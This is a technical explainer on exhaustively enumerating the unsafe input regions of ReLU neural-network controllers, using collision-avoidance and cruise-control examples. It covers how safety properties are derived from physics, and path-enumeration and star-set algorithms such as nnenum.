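# Finding every unsafe region of a neural-network controller, and what it costs

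## What it means to find every unsafe input of a neural-network controller

A neural-network controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system as input and outputs an action. Developers train these networks to drive cars, move robot arms and advise pilots. A safety property is a condition that the controller, or the system it controls, must always meet. For example, a car must never hit the one in front, and a network that advises pilots must never advise a turn toward another aircraft. An input for which the property fails is a counterexample, and the unsafe set is the set of all counterexamples.

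Most tools for checking neural networks stop at the first counterexample. This is enough to show that a controller is unsafe, but not how large the unsafe set is, where it lies, or whether it is in one piece or hundreds. Exhaustive enumeration answers these questions by producing a list of regions that provably covers the whole unsafe set. Methods that need less computation find only part of the set or estimate its size, with a stated guarantee about the error.

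### The controller in its loop

The system under control is the plant. In the discrete-time description that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, the plant has a state x_t at step t, the controller π picks an action a_t = π(x_t), and the equations of motion f give the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t). The controller then reads the new state, and the loop goes round again. (Lv and colleagues reserve "unsafe set" for the forbidden states themselves, such as the space an obstacle fills. That is a narrower use than the one above.)

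A real plant moves continuously, and the controller samples it at intervals. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an annual comparison of tools for such loops, includes a benchmark on a car's adaptive cruise control. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration. That acceleration changes the distance and the speeds, which the network reads at the next step.

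Because of the loop, a property can be either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop property constrains the network's output for given inputs in a single pass, while a closed-loop property constrains what the plant does over time. A run of individually reasonable outputs may still end in a crash, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, treat simple input-output properties as sanity checks that cannot guarantee safety over time. Checking the network alone can still be enough if the property already includes the physics, as in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer.

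### ReLU networks and activation regions

A typical neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The controllers discussed here usually use the ReLU function, max(0, x). A ReLU is on when its argument is positive, and it then returns the argument unchanged. Otherwise it is off and returns zero.

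All the bending in such a network comes from ReLUs switching between on and off. Suppose someone fixes, for every ReLU, which of the two it is. Each ReLU then just multiplies its argument by 1 or by 0, and a network with two hidden layers computes

y = A3 D2 (A2 D1 (A1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the A's are the weights, the b's are the constants, and D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With the D's fixed, the whole expression multiplies out to y = Cx + d. The network has become a single affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant.

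The argument of each first-layer ReLU is affine in x, so the ReLU is on exactly when x lies on one side of a hyperplane. Once the first layer's on/off pattern is fixed, the second layer's arguments are also affine in x, and so on through the network. A pattern for the whole network therefore corresponds to one linear inequality per ReLU. Within a bounded input range, the inputs that satisfy these inequalities form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, called an activation region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, define the region with a strict inequality for each ReLU that is on and a non-strict one for each that is off, so every input belongs to exactly one region.

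A network with s ReLUs has at most 2^s patterns. Many of these never occur because their inequalities contradict one another. For example, in a six-ReLU network that Stargalla and colleagues draw, only 7 of the 64 patterns occur. The number that occur can still be very large, and the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that it may grow exponentially with the network's depth.

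A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x1 − x2)

We will call this the example network. Its output y might be the strength of a steering command. The safety property is y < 0.5, so an input is unsafe when y ≥ 0.5. The first ReLU switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the second along the line x1 = x2. These lines are the diagonals of the input square, and they cut it into four triangles that meet at the center, (0.5, 0.5). Each triangle is one activation region.

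| Triangle | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Corners other than the center | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2·x1 − 1 |
| Top | on | off | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| Bottom | off | on | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | x1 − x2 |
| Left | off | off | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |

The input (0.9, 0.2) is a counterexample. The two arguments are 0.1 and 0.7, so both ReLUs are on and y = 0.8. The formula for the right triangle gives the same value, 2 × 0.9 − 1.

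### Decision, counting and enumeration

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, write a property as a pair of conditions. P picks out the inputs under study and Q describes the outputs that must not occur. For the example network, P says that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and Q says that y ≥ 0.5. The unsafe set is then

Γ = {x : P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) holds}

where N(x) is the network's output at x. Three questions about Γ have separate names and separate literatures.

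The decision question is whether Γ contains anything. Tools answer SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so SAT means the property fails. This is the standard form of neural-network verification, and it is already hard in the worst case. The field's main competition also scores tools on this question. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns ten points for proving a property or producing one valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. One entrant, NNV, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for a network, but the rules give no extra points for it.

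Counting measures the size of Γ, usually as the violation rate, which is the size of Γ divided by the size of the set of inputs that satisfy P. Size means the number of inputs when they are discrete and their volume when they are continuous. Marzari and colleagues calculate the rate for a toy network of their own with two inputs. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 inputs violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. A decision tool would return SAT for this network, as it would if only one grid point violated the property.

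Enumeration means computing Γ itself. A second paper from the same group, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), defines the problem for the safe part of the input space and notes that the definition also applies to the unsafe part. The same set can also be defined through the network's outputs. The inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs form the preimage of that set, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) treats enumeration as computing a preimage.

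An exact enumeration also answers the other two questions. The violation rate follows from the total volume of the pieces, with overlaps counted only once. The answers to those two questions don't give the enumeration. When the inputs are continuous, a violation rate of zero doesn't even rule out counterexamples. If the limit in the example network were 1 instead of 0.5, the unsafe inputs would be the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 1. An edge has no area, so the violation rate would be zero although counterexamples exist.

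### The collision-avoidance networks

The usual test case comes from ACAS X, a family of aircraft systems that detect a possible mid-air collision and advise a maneuver. Their logic is a table that scores every advisory for each encounter on a grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes, compared with 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer. Researchers have therefore compressed such tables into ReLU networks. The ACAS Xu networks, for unmanned aircraft, give turning advice. The prototype that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked in *Reluplex* consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five possible advisories. The VerticalCAS (VCAS) networks advise on climbing and descending. There are nine, one for each previous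 advisory. In the usual version, each takes as inputs the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

Julian and Kochenderfer released VerticalCAS as an open-source imitation of an early ACAS X prototype. Their networks shrink the advisory table from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and reproduce its advisory 94.9% of the time; the differences may or may not matter for safety. Papers use the name for networks of different sizes (five hidden layers of 25 neurons in the original, five of 20 in the 2026 benchmark, six of 45 in the work of Teuber and colleagues), so a run time for "VCAS" is hard to interpret without the size. Results on these networks also call for caution because the state spaces in the full specifications are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the open-source tables, according to Christensen and colleagues.

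### Why yes or no is not enough

Katz and colleagues checked whether the ACAS Xu networks ever give "clear of conflict" the worst score of the five advisories when an intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, which they should never do. The property failed on 35 networks, and the tool produced one counterexample for each. A single counterexample doesn't show whether a network fails in a small part of the input space or across most of it. Katz and colleagues later judged the failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. Checking that judgment across a whole network requires knowing which encounters fail.

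The violation rate ranks unsafe controllers, but it weights every input equally. Marzari and colleagues interpret it as the probability of a violation, which is correct for inputs drawn uniformly at random, but encounters between aircraft are not distributed that way. A controller with a lower rate than another could still be more dangerous if its violations occur in common encounters, so comparing their safety requires knowing where the violations are.

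Retraining has a similar problem, because a counterexample gives the training procedure only one place to correct, and the network may still fail nearby or elsewhere. Clement and colleagues argue that isolated violations provide little information about the shape of the failure set. They add that the standard gradient-based search covers only the area near its current point, so it can find no unsafe states even when some exist.

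A system with a fallback controller must check at each step whether the current input is one the network handles badly. A single counterexample or a percentage isn't enough for that check. For example, the "Safety Net" design that Christensen and colleagues study switches to a stored table entry wherever the network is known to err, so it needs a complete list of those places.

### Three things called a region

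Reports of enumeration results count "regions", and the word has at least three meanings.

A network's weights alone determine its activation regions, whatever property is being checked. A region may be wholly safe, wholly unsafe or mixed. It is a counterexample region if it contains at least one counterexample, even if other inputs in it are safe.

The analyst chooses the boxes in a grid. Each box is a product of intervals, such as 0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.9 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3, and the network may bend several times inside it. The example network has four activation regions whatever the grid, but a grid with steps of 0.1 has 100 boxes and one with steps of 0.01 has 10,000. Checking a box covers every input inside it, including those between grid points that a check of the points alone would miss. Christensen and colleagues compare their networks with the table at every grid point, 53,792 of them for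 each horizontal network, whereas an earlier study of the same design checked 304,000 boxes.

A connected patch is a part of the unsafe set in which one can move between any two inputs without passing through a safe one. It depends on both the network and the property, and it is probably what an engineer has in mind when asking how many separate faults a controller has. A patch can cross the borders between activation regions because the network's output is continuous, so if the output is well above the limit at a point on a border, it is also above the limit nearby on both sides. Teuber and colleagues list 49,428 counterexample regions for one of the vertical networks. These are polytopes, many of which may join up, so the number of separate patches could be far smaller. When the property is a single linear inequality, the unsafe part of each activation region is convex and therefore connected,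 so there cannot be more patches than counterexample regions. A property with curved boundaries or several alternatives can split the unsafe part of one activation region into many pieces.

Definitions vary even for the network alone. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in the literature. All six give four regions for the example network. For Stargalla and colleagues' own six-ReLU network, the count is seven if every activation region counts, five if only the full-dimensional ones do, and three if the definition merges neighbors that share the same affine function. "Counterexample region" has no settled meaning either. In *VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting unsafe controllers, it means a set of states some steps before a violation, early enough for a different action to prevent it.

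## Writing down the property whose violations will be listed

The unsafe set depends on the property as much as on the network. If an engineer changes a reaction time or a braking force in the property, the list of unsafe regions changes even if the network stays the same. Violations have a more definite physical meaning when the property comes from the equations of motion.

### A property of the network alone

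The "clear of conflict" property that failed on 35 ACAS Xu networks is the second of ten that Katz and colleagues wrote, and papers usually call it property 2. It applies to inputs that meet three conditions:

- the distance to the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

The two angles can take any value. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, and property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. P is the three conditions above, and Q is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is at least as high as each of the other four. These are all linear inequalities, which standard verification tools accept directly.

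Katz and colleagues tested the property on 36 networks, leaving out the nine for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Later work, including *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), uses all 45, so a count of failing networks is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which set was tested.

The property contains no equations of motion. Even if the two aircraft fly straight at each other, with the faster one at 1,200 feet per second (the highest speed in any of the ten properties), they need at least 44 seconds to meet. The network can issue many more advisories in that time, so a violation is weak evidence of a coming collision. Satisfying the property is also weak evidence of safety, because a network would pass even if it gave "clear of conflict" the second-highest score and advised a turn toward the intruder.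 Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories prevents collisions, and suggested combining their tool with existing proofs about where the ACAS X table is safe.

### Deriving a property from the physics

Teuber and colleagues give a general form of this combination. Their method, VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state and lets the controller choose among them. Once someone has proved that every controller obeying the rule is safe, it's enough to check that the network obeys it.

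In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) illustrate the steps with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car moves along a line, and its position p must stay positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds.

1. **The envelope.** The controller may choose any velocity for which p + Tv > 0. If p = 3 and T = 1, for example, it may choose −2 but not −4.

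2. **The proof.** The safety claim is a formula of differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computation with differential equations. It has the form

   start → [(control; plant)*] safe

The star means the loop runs any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The plant may run for any time up to T, so the formula also covers the moments between decisions. Engineers prove such formulas with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

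3. **The invariant.** The proof relies on a set of states that the system cannot leave while the controller takes only permitted actions. For this car, the set is p > 0.

4. **The monitor.** A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the newly chosen action, and any action that satisfies the formula is one the envelope permits. Here the monitor is essentially p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the new velocity.

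5. **The query.** A verifier then searches for an input at which the invariant holds and the monitor fails when v⁺ is the network's output.

The inputs that satisfy this query make up the unsafe set. Unlike in property 2, the forbidden outputs change with the state, so a single condition has to cover inputs and outputs together.

Writing the envelope is the hard part, but an existing one can be reused. Teuber and colleagues take their aircraft envelope from earlier work on ACAS X. Tools can also construct envelopes. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch of the controller with the conditions left blank and fills them in automatically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes which states the system can reach over a short time, uses the result to find an invariant, and derives the logical proof from that.

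### Cruise control with numbers

Teuber and colleagues' main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the follower is catching up. The paper's formulas use inconsistent signs, so here a positive acceleration a always means braking, which makes v rise. Full braking raises v at rate B, and the controller acts at least once every T seconds.

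A car closing at speed |v| needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing under full braking. The invariant requires that the gap be at least this long:

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

When the two sides are equal, full braking reduces the gap to zero just as the car stops closing, which violates the safety condition p > 0. Kabra and colleagues use a strict inequality to avoid this edge case in a similar example about trains.

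The envelope always permits full braking. It permits idling, which means keeping the relative speed constant, only if

2B(p + Tv) > v²

because the gap will have changed to p + Tv by the next decision and must still be long enough to brake in. For any other acceleration a, the condition is

2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²

together with a check that the gap doesn't reach zero partway through the cycle. This check matters when the car brakes hard enough to stop closing before the cycle ends, because the gap is then smallest in the middle.

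Suppose that B = 5 m/s², T = 1 s and v = −20 m/s, so v² = 400. Whether idling is a violation depends on the gap:

| Gap p | 2Bp | 2B(p + Tv) | If the network idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 300 | 100 | Outside the invariant, so the query ignores it |
| 50 m | 500 | 300 | Violation |
| 70 m | 700 | 500 | Permitted |

At 50 m no crash has happened, and the car can still avoid one. Full braking takes 40 m, leaving 10 m to spare. The monitor also accepts gentler braking, as long as it is above about 2.34 m/s². If the car idles for the full second, however, the gap shrinks to 30 m while the braking distance is still 40 m. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the car in front two seconds later, at a relative speed of 10 m/s.

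The v² in these formulas makes the query nonlinear, so standard verifiers cannot solve it without the extra steps described under "Properties with nonlinear physics".

### Why no violations means safety for unlimited time

Teuber and colleagues prove that a network can replace a proven envelope and keep the system safe for any number of cycles, provided that a sound verifier finds no input at which the envelope's invariant holds and the network's action fails the envelope's monitor. The theorem covers ReLU networks and many others, including those with sigmoid functions.

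The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. The system starts in the invariant, because the envelope's proof requires every permitted starting state to be in it. Suppose the system is in the invariant at the beginning of some cycle. The verifier found no violations, so the network's action passes the monitor, and the envelope therefore allows it. The envelope's proof shows that after any allowed action, the plant stays safe and is in the invariant again when the next cycle begins. The same argument then applies to every later cycle.

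The verifier therefore does not need to simulate the car. It checks one pass through the network for every state in the invariant, and the proof about the envelope covers the motion. T limits the time between decisions, not the length of the trip. Methods that follow the plant for a finite number of steps give a guarantee only for those steps.

### What a violation means

A violation means that the network has left the envelope and the proof no longer applies, but a crash need not follow. In the example with the 50 m gap, idling leads to a crash if the next decision comes a full second later. If the controller acts again within half a second, the gap is still more than 40 m and full braking prevents the crash. The car in front might also speed up, or the real brakes might be stronger than B. In their highway study, Prebet and colleagues found that only some of the listed regions led to crashes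 in simulation.

The parameters in the property also determine what counts as a violation. With T = 0.1 s instead of 1 s, the property permits idling at a gap of 50 m, because 2B(p + Tv) is then 480. Teuber and colleagues use T = 0.1 and B = 100 in their experiments. With that braking force, the invariant at v = −20 starts at a gap of 2 instead of 40.

A tighter envelope produces more violations. In the example with T = 1 s, idling at v = −20 m/s is a violation for gaps from 40 to 60 m. An engineer might double the safety margin and permit idling only if 2B(p + 2Tv) > v². The new envelope is still provably safe, because it permits fewer actions than the old one, but idling is now a violation for gaps from 40 to 80 m. If a network idles throughout this range, its unsafe set would double in width even though the network is the same. An envelope that permits only full braking is also safe, but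 almost everything a useful controller does would violate it.

For this reason, the best envelope is the most permissive one that someone can prove safe. In the ideal envelope, as Kabra and colleagues define it, the invariant contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever, and the envelope permits every action that keeps the system in that set until the next decision. Violations of this envelope are more serious than most, because in the worst case the system ends up in a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. But enlarging the invariant can add violations, since the query then covers more states, so a shorter list may just mean that the analyst checked fewer states.

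Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much the choice of property matters. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of a safe advisory for VerticalCAS. Under the first, an advisory is safe if following it for the whole encounter avoids a near mid-air collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). This definition classes advisories as unsafe even when the system could correct them a second later. Under the second, an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a stronger or reversed advisory at the next step would still prevent a near mid-air collision.

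The networks were checked for advisories that were not safeable in states where another advisory was. Of 42,032 separate queries, 3,957 returned a counterexample. Some counterexamples exposed real faults, such as "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Many others lay on the border between two advisories. In some cases the region where "climb" is unsafe touches the region where "descend" is unsafe at a single point, and the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point. A trained network is an approximation and will almost always miss the point slightly.

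Julian and colleagues consider this requirement too strict and propose checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable. This would probably remove many of the border cases, but it would also remove the states where only one advisory works, and a wrong advisory matters most there.

The property also depends on how the other aircraft is assumed to behave. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lets the intruder maneuver within limits. An advisory must then avoid every path the intruder could take, so fewer advisories are provably safe in a given state. If the intruder is more maneuverable than one's own aircraft, no strategy can guarantee safety. Julian and Kochenderfer similarly found that a network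 they had proved safe could be potentially unsafe under looser limits on how the aircraft move.

Teuber and colleagues proved two of the vertical networks safe, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", under the assumption that intruders fly level. When they let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks.

### Which states to leave out

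The list should exclude states the system never reaches and states where no controller could help. The invariant removes many of these. For example, if the gap is 30 m and the car is closing at 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s², it will crash whatever the network does, as long as the car in front keeps its speed, so there is no point in calling the network's action unsafe.

The invariant can also exclude harmless states. The cruise-control formula uses v², so it treats a fast-growing gap like a fast-shrinking one. With B = 5 m/s², a car 10 m behind another and falling back at 15 m/s is outside the invariant, although it is in no immediate danger. The proof doesn't cover trips that start there, and an enumeration won't list the network's errors there.

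A second restriction comes from the range of inputs on which the developers trained the network. VerSAILLE lets the analyst add such ranges to the property. For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues use gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The invariant covers about 47% of that rectangle. Within these limits, about 3% of the inputs to one of their networks led to unsafe actions. For the vertical networks with level-flying intruders, the ranges are

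- a relative altitude of up to 8,000 feet in either direction;
- a climb or descent rate of up to 100 feet per second;
- 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The guarantee then applies only to trips that stay within the ranges. If the gap grows beyond 100, the car leaves the region the proof covers, and it could return with a closing speed that puts it outside the invariant. Someone has to show separately that this cannot happen, or provide a fallback controller for when it does.

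The property needs further conditions when the network has inputs that the physical model lacks. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues also receives the states of up to three more cars, so its property includes assumptions about their speeds and about how the inputs represent a missing car. In other cases, the physics depends on a quantity that the network doesn't receive. VerticalCAS has no input for the horizontal closing speed, so Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the aircraft may never regain horizontal separation. This makes the unsafe region larger than it is in most real encounters.

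An exclusion can also hide real faults. Teuber and colleagues ignore "clear of conflict" advisories in their aircraft study, as earlier work did, so their two safety proofs cover only the other advisories. Julian and colleagues used a different property, and "clear of conflict" accounted for 2,605 of their 3,957 counterexamples, about two thirds.

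## Listing the exact regions of a piecewise-linear network

When the property consists of linear inequalities, as property 2 for ACAS Xu does, the unsafe set of a ReLU network is a finite collection of polytopes. Within each activation region the network is a single affine function y = Cx + d, so a linear condition on the output is also a linear condition on the input. Adding that condition to the inequalities that define the region gives the region's unsafe part.

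Two procedures find all of these parts. The first uses an ordinary verifier to find one counterexample at a time and extends each one to a region. The second sends the whole input set through the network and splits it wherever a ReLU switches. Both need an extra step when the property is nonlinear, as in the cruise-control example.

### From one counterexample to a whole region

A verifier that finds a violation returns a single input. Running the network on that input gives its on/off pattern, which identifies the activation region and the affine function there. Teuber and colleagues use this to turn any sound and complete verifier into an enumeration tool. The program records the polytope, excludes it from the search and calls the verifier again:

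```
list = empty
repeat:
    ask the verifier for an input x such that
        P(x) and Q(N(x)) hold, and
        x is in none of the polytopes on the list
    if the answer is UNSAT: return the list
    read the on/off pattern of the ReLUs at x
    R      = polytope of all inputs with this pattern
    (C, d) = affine function for this pattern
    add (R, C, d) to the list
```

The loop must end because the number of patterns is finite and each new counterexample has a new pattern, since it lies outside every polytope on the list. If the final list has k regions, the verifier has run k + 1 times.

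The last verifier call proves that the list is complete by showing that no input outside the listed polytopes violates the property. If the verifier runs out of time before that call succeeds, the regions found so far are still genuine, but there may be others.

The program finds the exact unsafe part of a listed region R by keeping only the inputs x in R for which P(x) and Q(Cx + d) both hold.

The exclusions make later calls harder. An input is outside R if it breaks at least one of R's inequalities, so each exclusion adds a choice between alternatives to the query. For an ACAS Xu network, R has up to 300 inequalities, one per ReLU, although many may be redundant. Standard verifiers take input conditions as a list of inequalities that must all hold, so using one requires first splitting the remaining space into pieces of that form. Teuber and colleagues used path enumeration, the second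 procedure, in their experiments instead of the loop, so their run times don't indicate how fast the loop is.

### Sending the whole input set through the network

The idea behind path enumeration is older than the tools that made it practical. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) gives the exact output of a layer of n ReLUs as a union of pieces: one where every argument is positive, one where every argument is negative, and up to 2^n − 2 mixed ones. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, go through the neurons one at a time and split the set only where they have to. At each ReLU, the program checks which signs the argument can take over the current set:

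- If it is never negative, the set stays as it is.
- If it is never positive, the program sets that coordinate to zero.
- If it can have either sign, the program cuts the set in two where the argument is zero. It sets the coordinate to zero in the negative half and continues with each half separately.

Each set that reaches the output has followed one path through the network, which means one on/off pattern.

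The program needs a way to store these sets that makes each operation cheap. Polytopes described by inequalities are a poor choice, because there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine map to them in high dimensions. Bak and colleagues use star sets. A star set consists of a vector c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and it contains the points

x = c + Gα, for all α in P

Applying the affine map Ax + b to the set changes c to Ac + b and G to AG, and leaves P unchanged. Restricting the set to u·x ≤ e adds the inequality (uG)α ≤ e − u·c to P. Finding the largest or smallest value of a coordinate means solving a linear program over P, that is, optimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For ACAS Xu, P has only five dimensions, even though each layer has 50 neurons.

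Star sets also make it easy to trace unsafe outputs back to inputs. At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the input set, so α is the network's input, and it remains so in every layer. P therefore collects the conditions that the original input must satisfy to follow this path. At the output, the program adds the condition for a violation to P, and the inputs that still satisfy P are the exact unsafe part of that activation region. Bak and colleagues stop at the first nonempty unsafe set, whereas a full enumeration records it and continues.

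### The example network in full

For the example network, the input set is the unit square and α = (x1, x2). The weights of the first layer turn the star set into

c = (−1, 0), G = [1 1; 1 −1]

so its two coordinates are x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2. Over the square, the first coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and the program cuts the square along x1 + x2 = 1. In each half, the second coordinate still runs from −1 to 1, so the program cuts both halves along x1 = x2. This produces the four triangles. The output layer adds the two coordinates together, and the program then imposes y ≥ 0.5 on each triangle:

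| Triangle | What y ≥ 0.5 requires | Corners of the unsafe part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x1 ≥ 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 3/16 |
| Top | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 1/16 |
| Bottom | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0), (0.5, 0) | 1/16 |
| Left | 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible | None | 0 |

The loop finds the same regions with four calls to the verifier. Suppose the first call returns (0.9, 0.2), where both ReLUs are on. The program lists the right triangle and excludes it. The second call might return (0.7, 0.95), where only the first ReLU is on, and the third (0.7, 0.1), where only the second is on. Only the left triangle then remains. The output there is always zero, so the fourth call returns UNSAT.

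The unsafe parts have a total area of 5/16, so the violation rate is 31.25%. They form one connected patch, shaped like a closing square bracket. The right part shares the edge from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1) with the top part, and the edge from (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0) with the bottom part. An engineer would probably call this one fault, but the enumeration lists three regions. The three whole triangles cover 3/4 of the square, more than twice the unsafe area.

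The number of counterexample regions can change even if the controller's behavior doesn't. Suppose we add two ReLUs that both compute max(0, x2 − 0.5), and the output layer adds one and subtracts the other. The two terms cancel, so the output is the same for every input, but the line x2 = 0.5 now cuts the right triangle in two. Both pieces contain violations, so the count rises from three to four.

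A region count gives neither the number of distinct faults nor the unsafe volume. To count faults, a program has to find which unsafe parts touch and group them into patches. To measure the unsafe volume, it has to add up the volume of only the unsafe part of each region.

### What each procedure repeats and saves

Each call to the verifier in the loop starts a new search, so the verifier may have to prove again that an area is safe. But many verifiers can prove a large area safe in one step by calculating rough bounds on the output.

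Path enumeration computes the early layers once for all regions that share the start of a path, and it reaches each region only once. But it also follows every path that leads to safe outputs. In an extreme case from Bak and colleagues, Property 1 for ACAS Xu limits one output to 1,500, and on one of the networks that output never exceeds 1. A tool that uses rough bounds can prove the property almost at once, while path enumeration still goes through every region. The loop is therefore probably better when a few unsafe regions lie in a large safe space, and path enumeration when much of the space is unsafe.

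Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) lists the regions by moving from neighbor to neighbor. It starts in one activation region, finds the faces that border on other regions, and works out each neighbor's pattern by flipping the ReLUs that switch at the shared face. It repeats this for each new region until it has covered the input space. Unlike methods that finish one layer for all regions before starting the next, it still has a usable partial list if it stops early, and it can move finished regions out of memory and keep only their on/off patterns. Path enumeration has much the same advantages if it follows each path to the end before starting another. Knowing which regions are neighbors also helps group unsafe parts into patches.

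When only part of the input space matters, a program can skip whole branches of the search. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, need only the activation regions that meet the border of a safe set, because a system that starts inside the set can leave it only by crossing that border. If a region from an early layer does not meet the border, they discard it without computing the smaller regions that later layers would divide it into.

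### How nnenum made path enumeration faster

Bak and colleagues built their improvements into a tool called nnenum and tested them on four ACAS Xu properties for each of the 45 networks, 180 cases in total. Each case had a ten-minute limit on a laptop.

| Version | Cases finished within ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first (all paths advance together) | About 90 |
| Depth-first (one path at a time) | About 120 |
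| Depth-first, with fewer linear programs | About 145 |
| All improvements, on 12 threads | 180 |

Depth-first search would lose most of its speed advantage in a full enumeration. The speedup came mainly from unsafe networks, where the program found a violation sooner and stopped. On safe networks, the versions with and without depth-first search both had to follow every path and took about the same time. Depth-first search still needs much less memory.

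The other improvements do help a full enumeration, because they reduce the work at each ReLU. Checking whether a ReLU can switch takes up to two linear programs, one for the smallest value of its argument and one for the largest. nnenum avoids many of these, partly by carrying along one known point from the current set. If the argument is positive at that point, only the smallest value needs to be computed, so one linear program is enough.

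Second, it keeps a zonotope around each star set. A zonotope has the same form, c + Gα, but α ranges over a box instead of a general polytope, so a simple sum gives the largest and smallest values. If the zonotope's range doesn't include zero, the ReLU cannot switch and no linear program is needed. Together, the two changes raised the number of finished cases from about 120 to about 145.

Two further changes brought smaller gains. nnenum checks all the ReLUs in a layer before it splits the set, because a ReLU that cannot switch anywhere in a set cannot switch in either half. It also shrinks the zonotope's box after each split. A quick method that uses only the newest inequality worked better than finding the tightest possible box, which takes two linear programs per input dimension.

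Together, the improvements made nnenum much faster than NNV, the original implementation of path enumeration with star sets. On property 9, both followed the same 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88, partly because nnenum ran on 12 threads. The time per path fell from about 37 milliseconds to about 0.26. On property 7, which covers the whole input space, nnenum still went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

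### Discarding safe sets before they split

To follow fewer paths, a program has to recognize safe sets early. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, developed a way to do this because they wanted to retrain unsafe networks on their complete unsafe sets and didn't need the safe regions. Before a set enters a layer, their program calculates a rough outer bound on everything the rest of the network could output for it. If the bound doesn't overlap the forbidden outputs, the program discards the set. Otherwise it splits the set exactly, as path enumeration does, and checks each piece before the next layer. The bound can be too large but never too small, so the program never discards a set that contains a violation.

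Yang and colleagues also store the sets differently, as a list of each polytope's corners and a table showing which corners lie on which faces. An affine map moves the corners but leaves the table unchanged, and their program can read the largest and smallest values of a coordinate from the corners without solving a linear program. It also records which activation region each output set came from. When an output set overlaps the forbidden outputs, the program uses this record to find the matching part of the input space.

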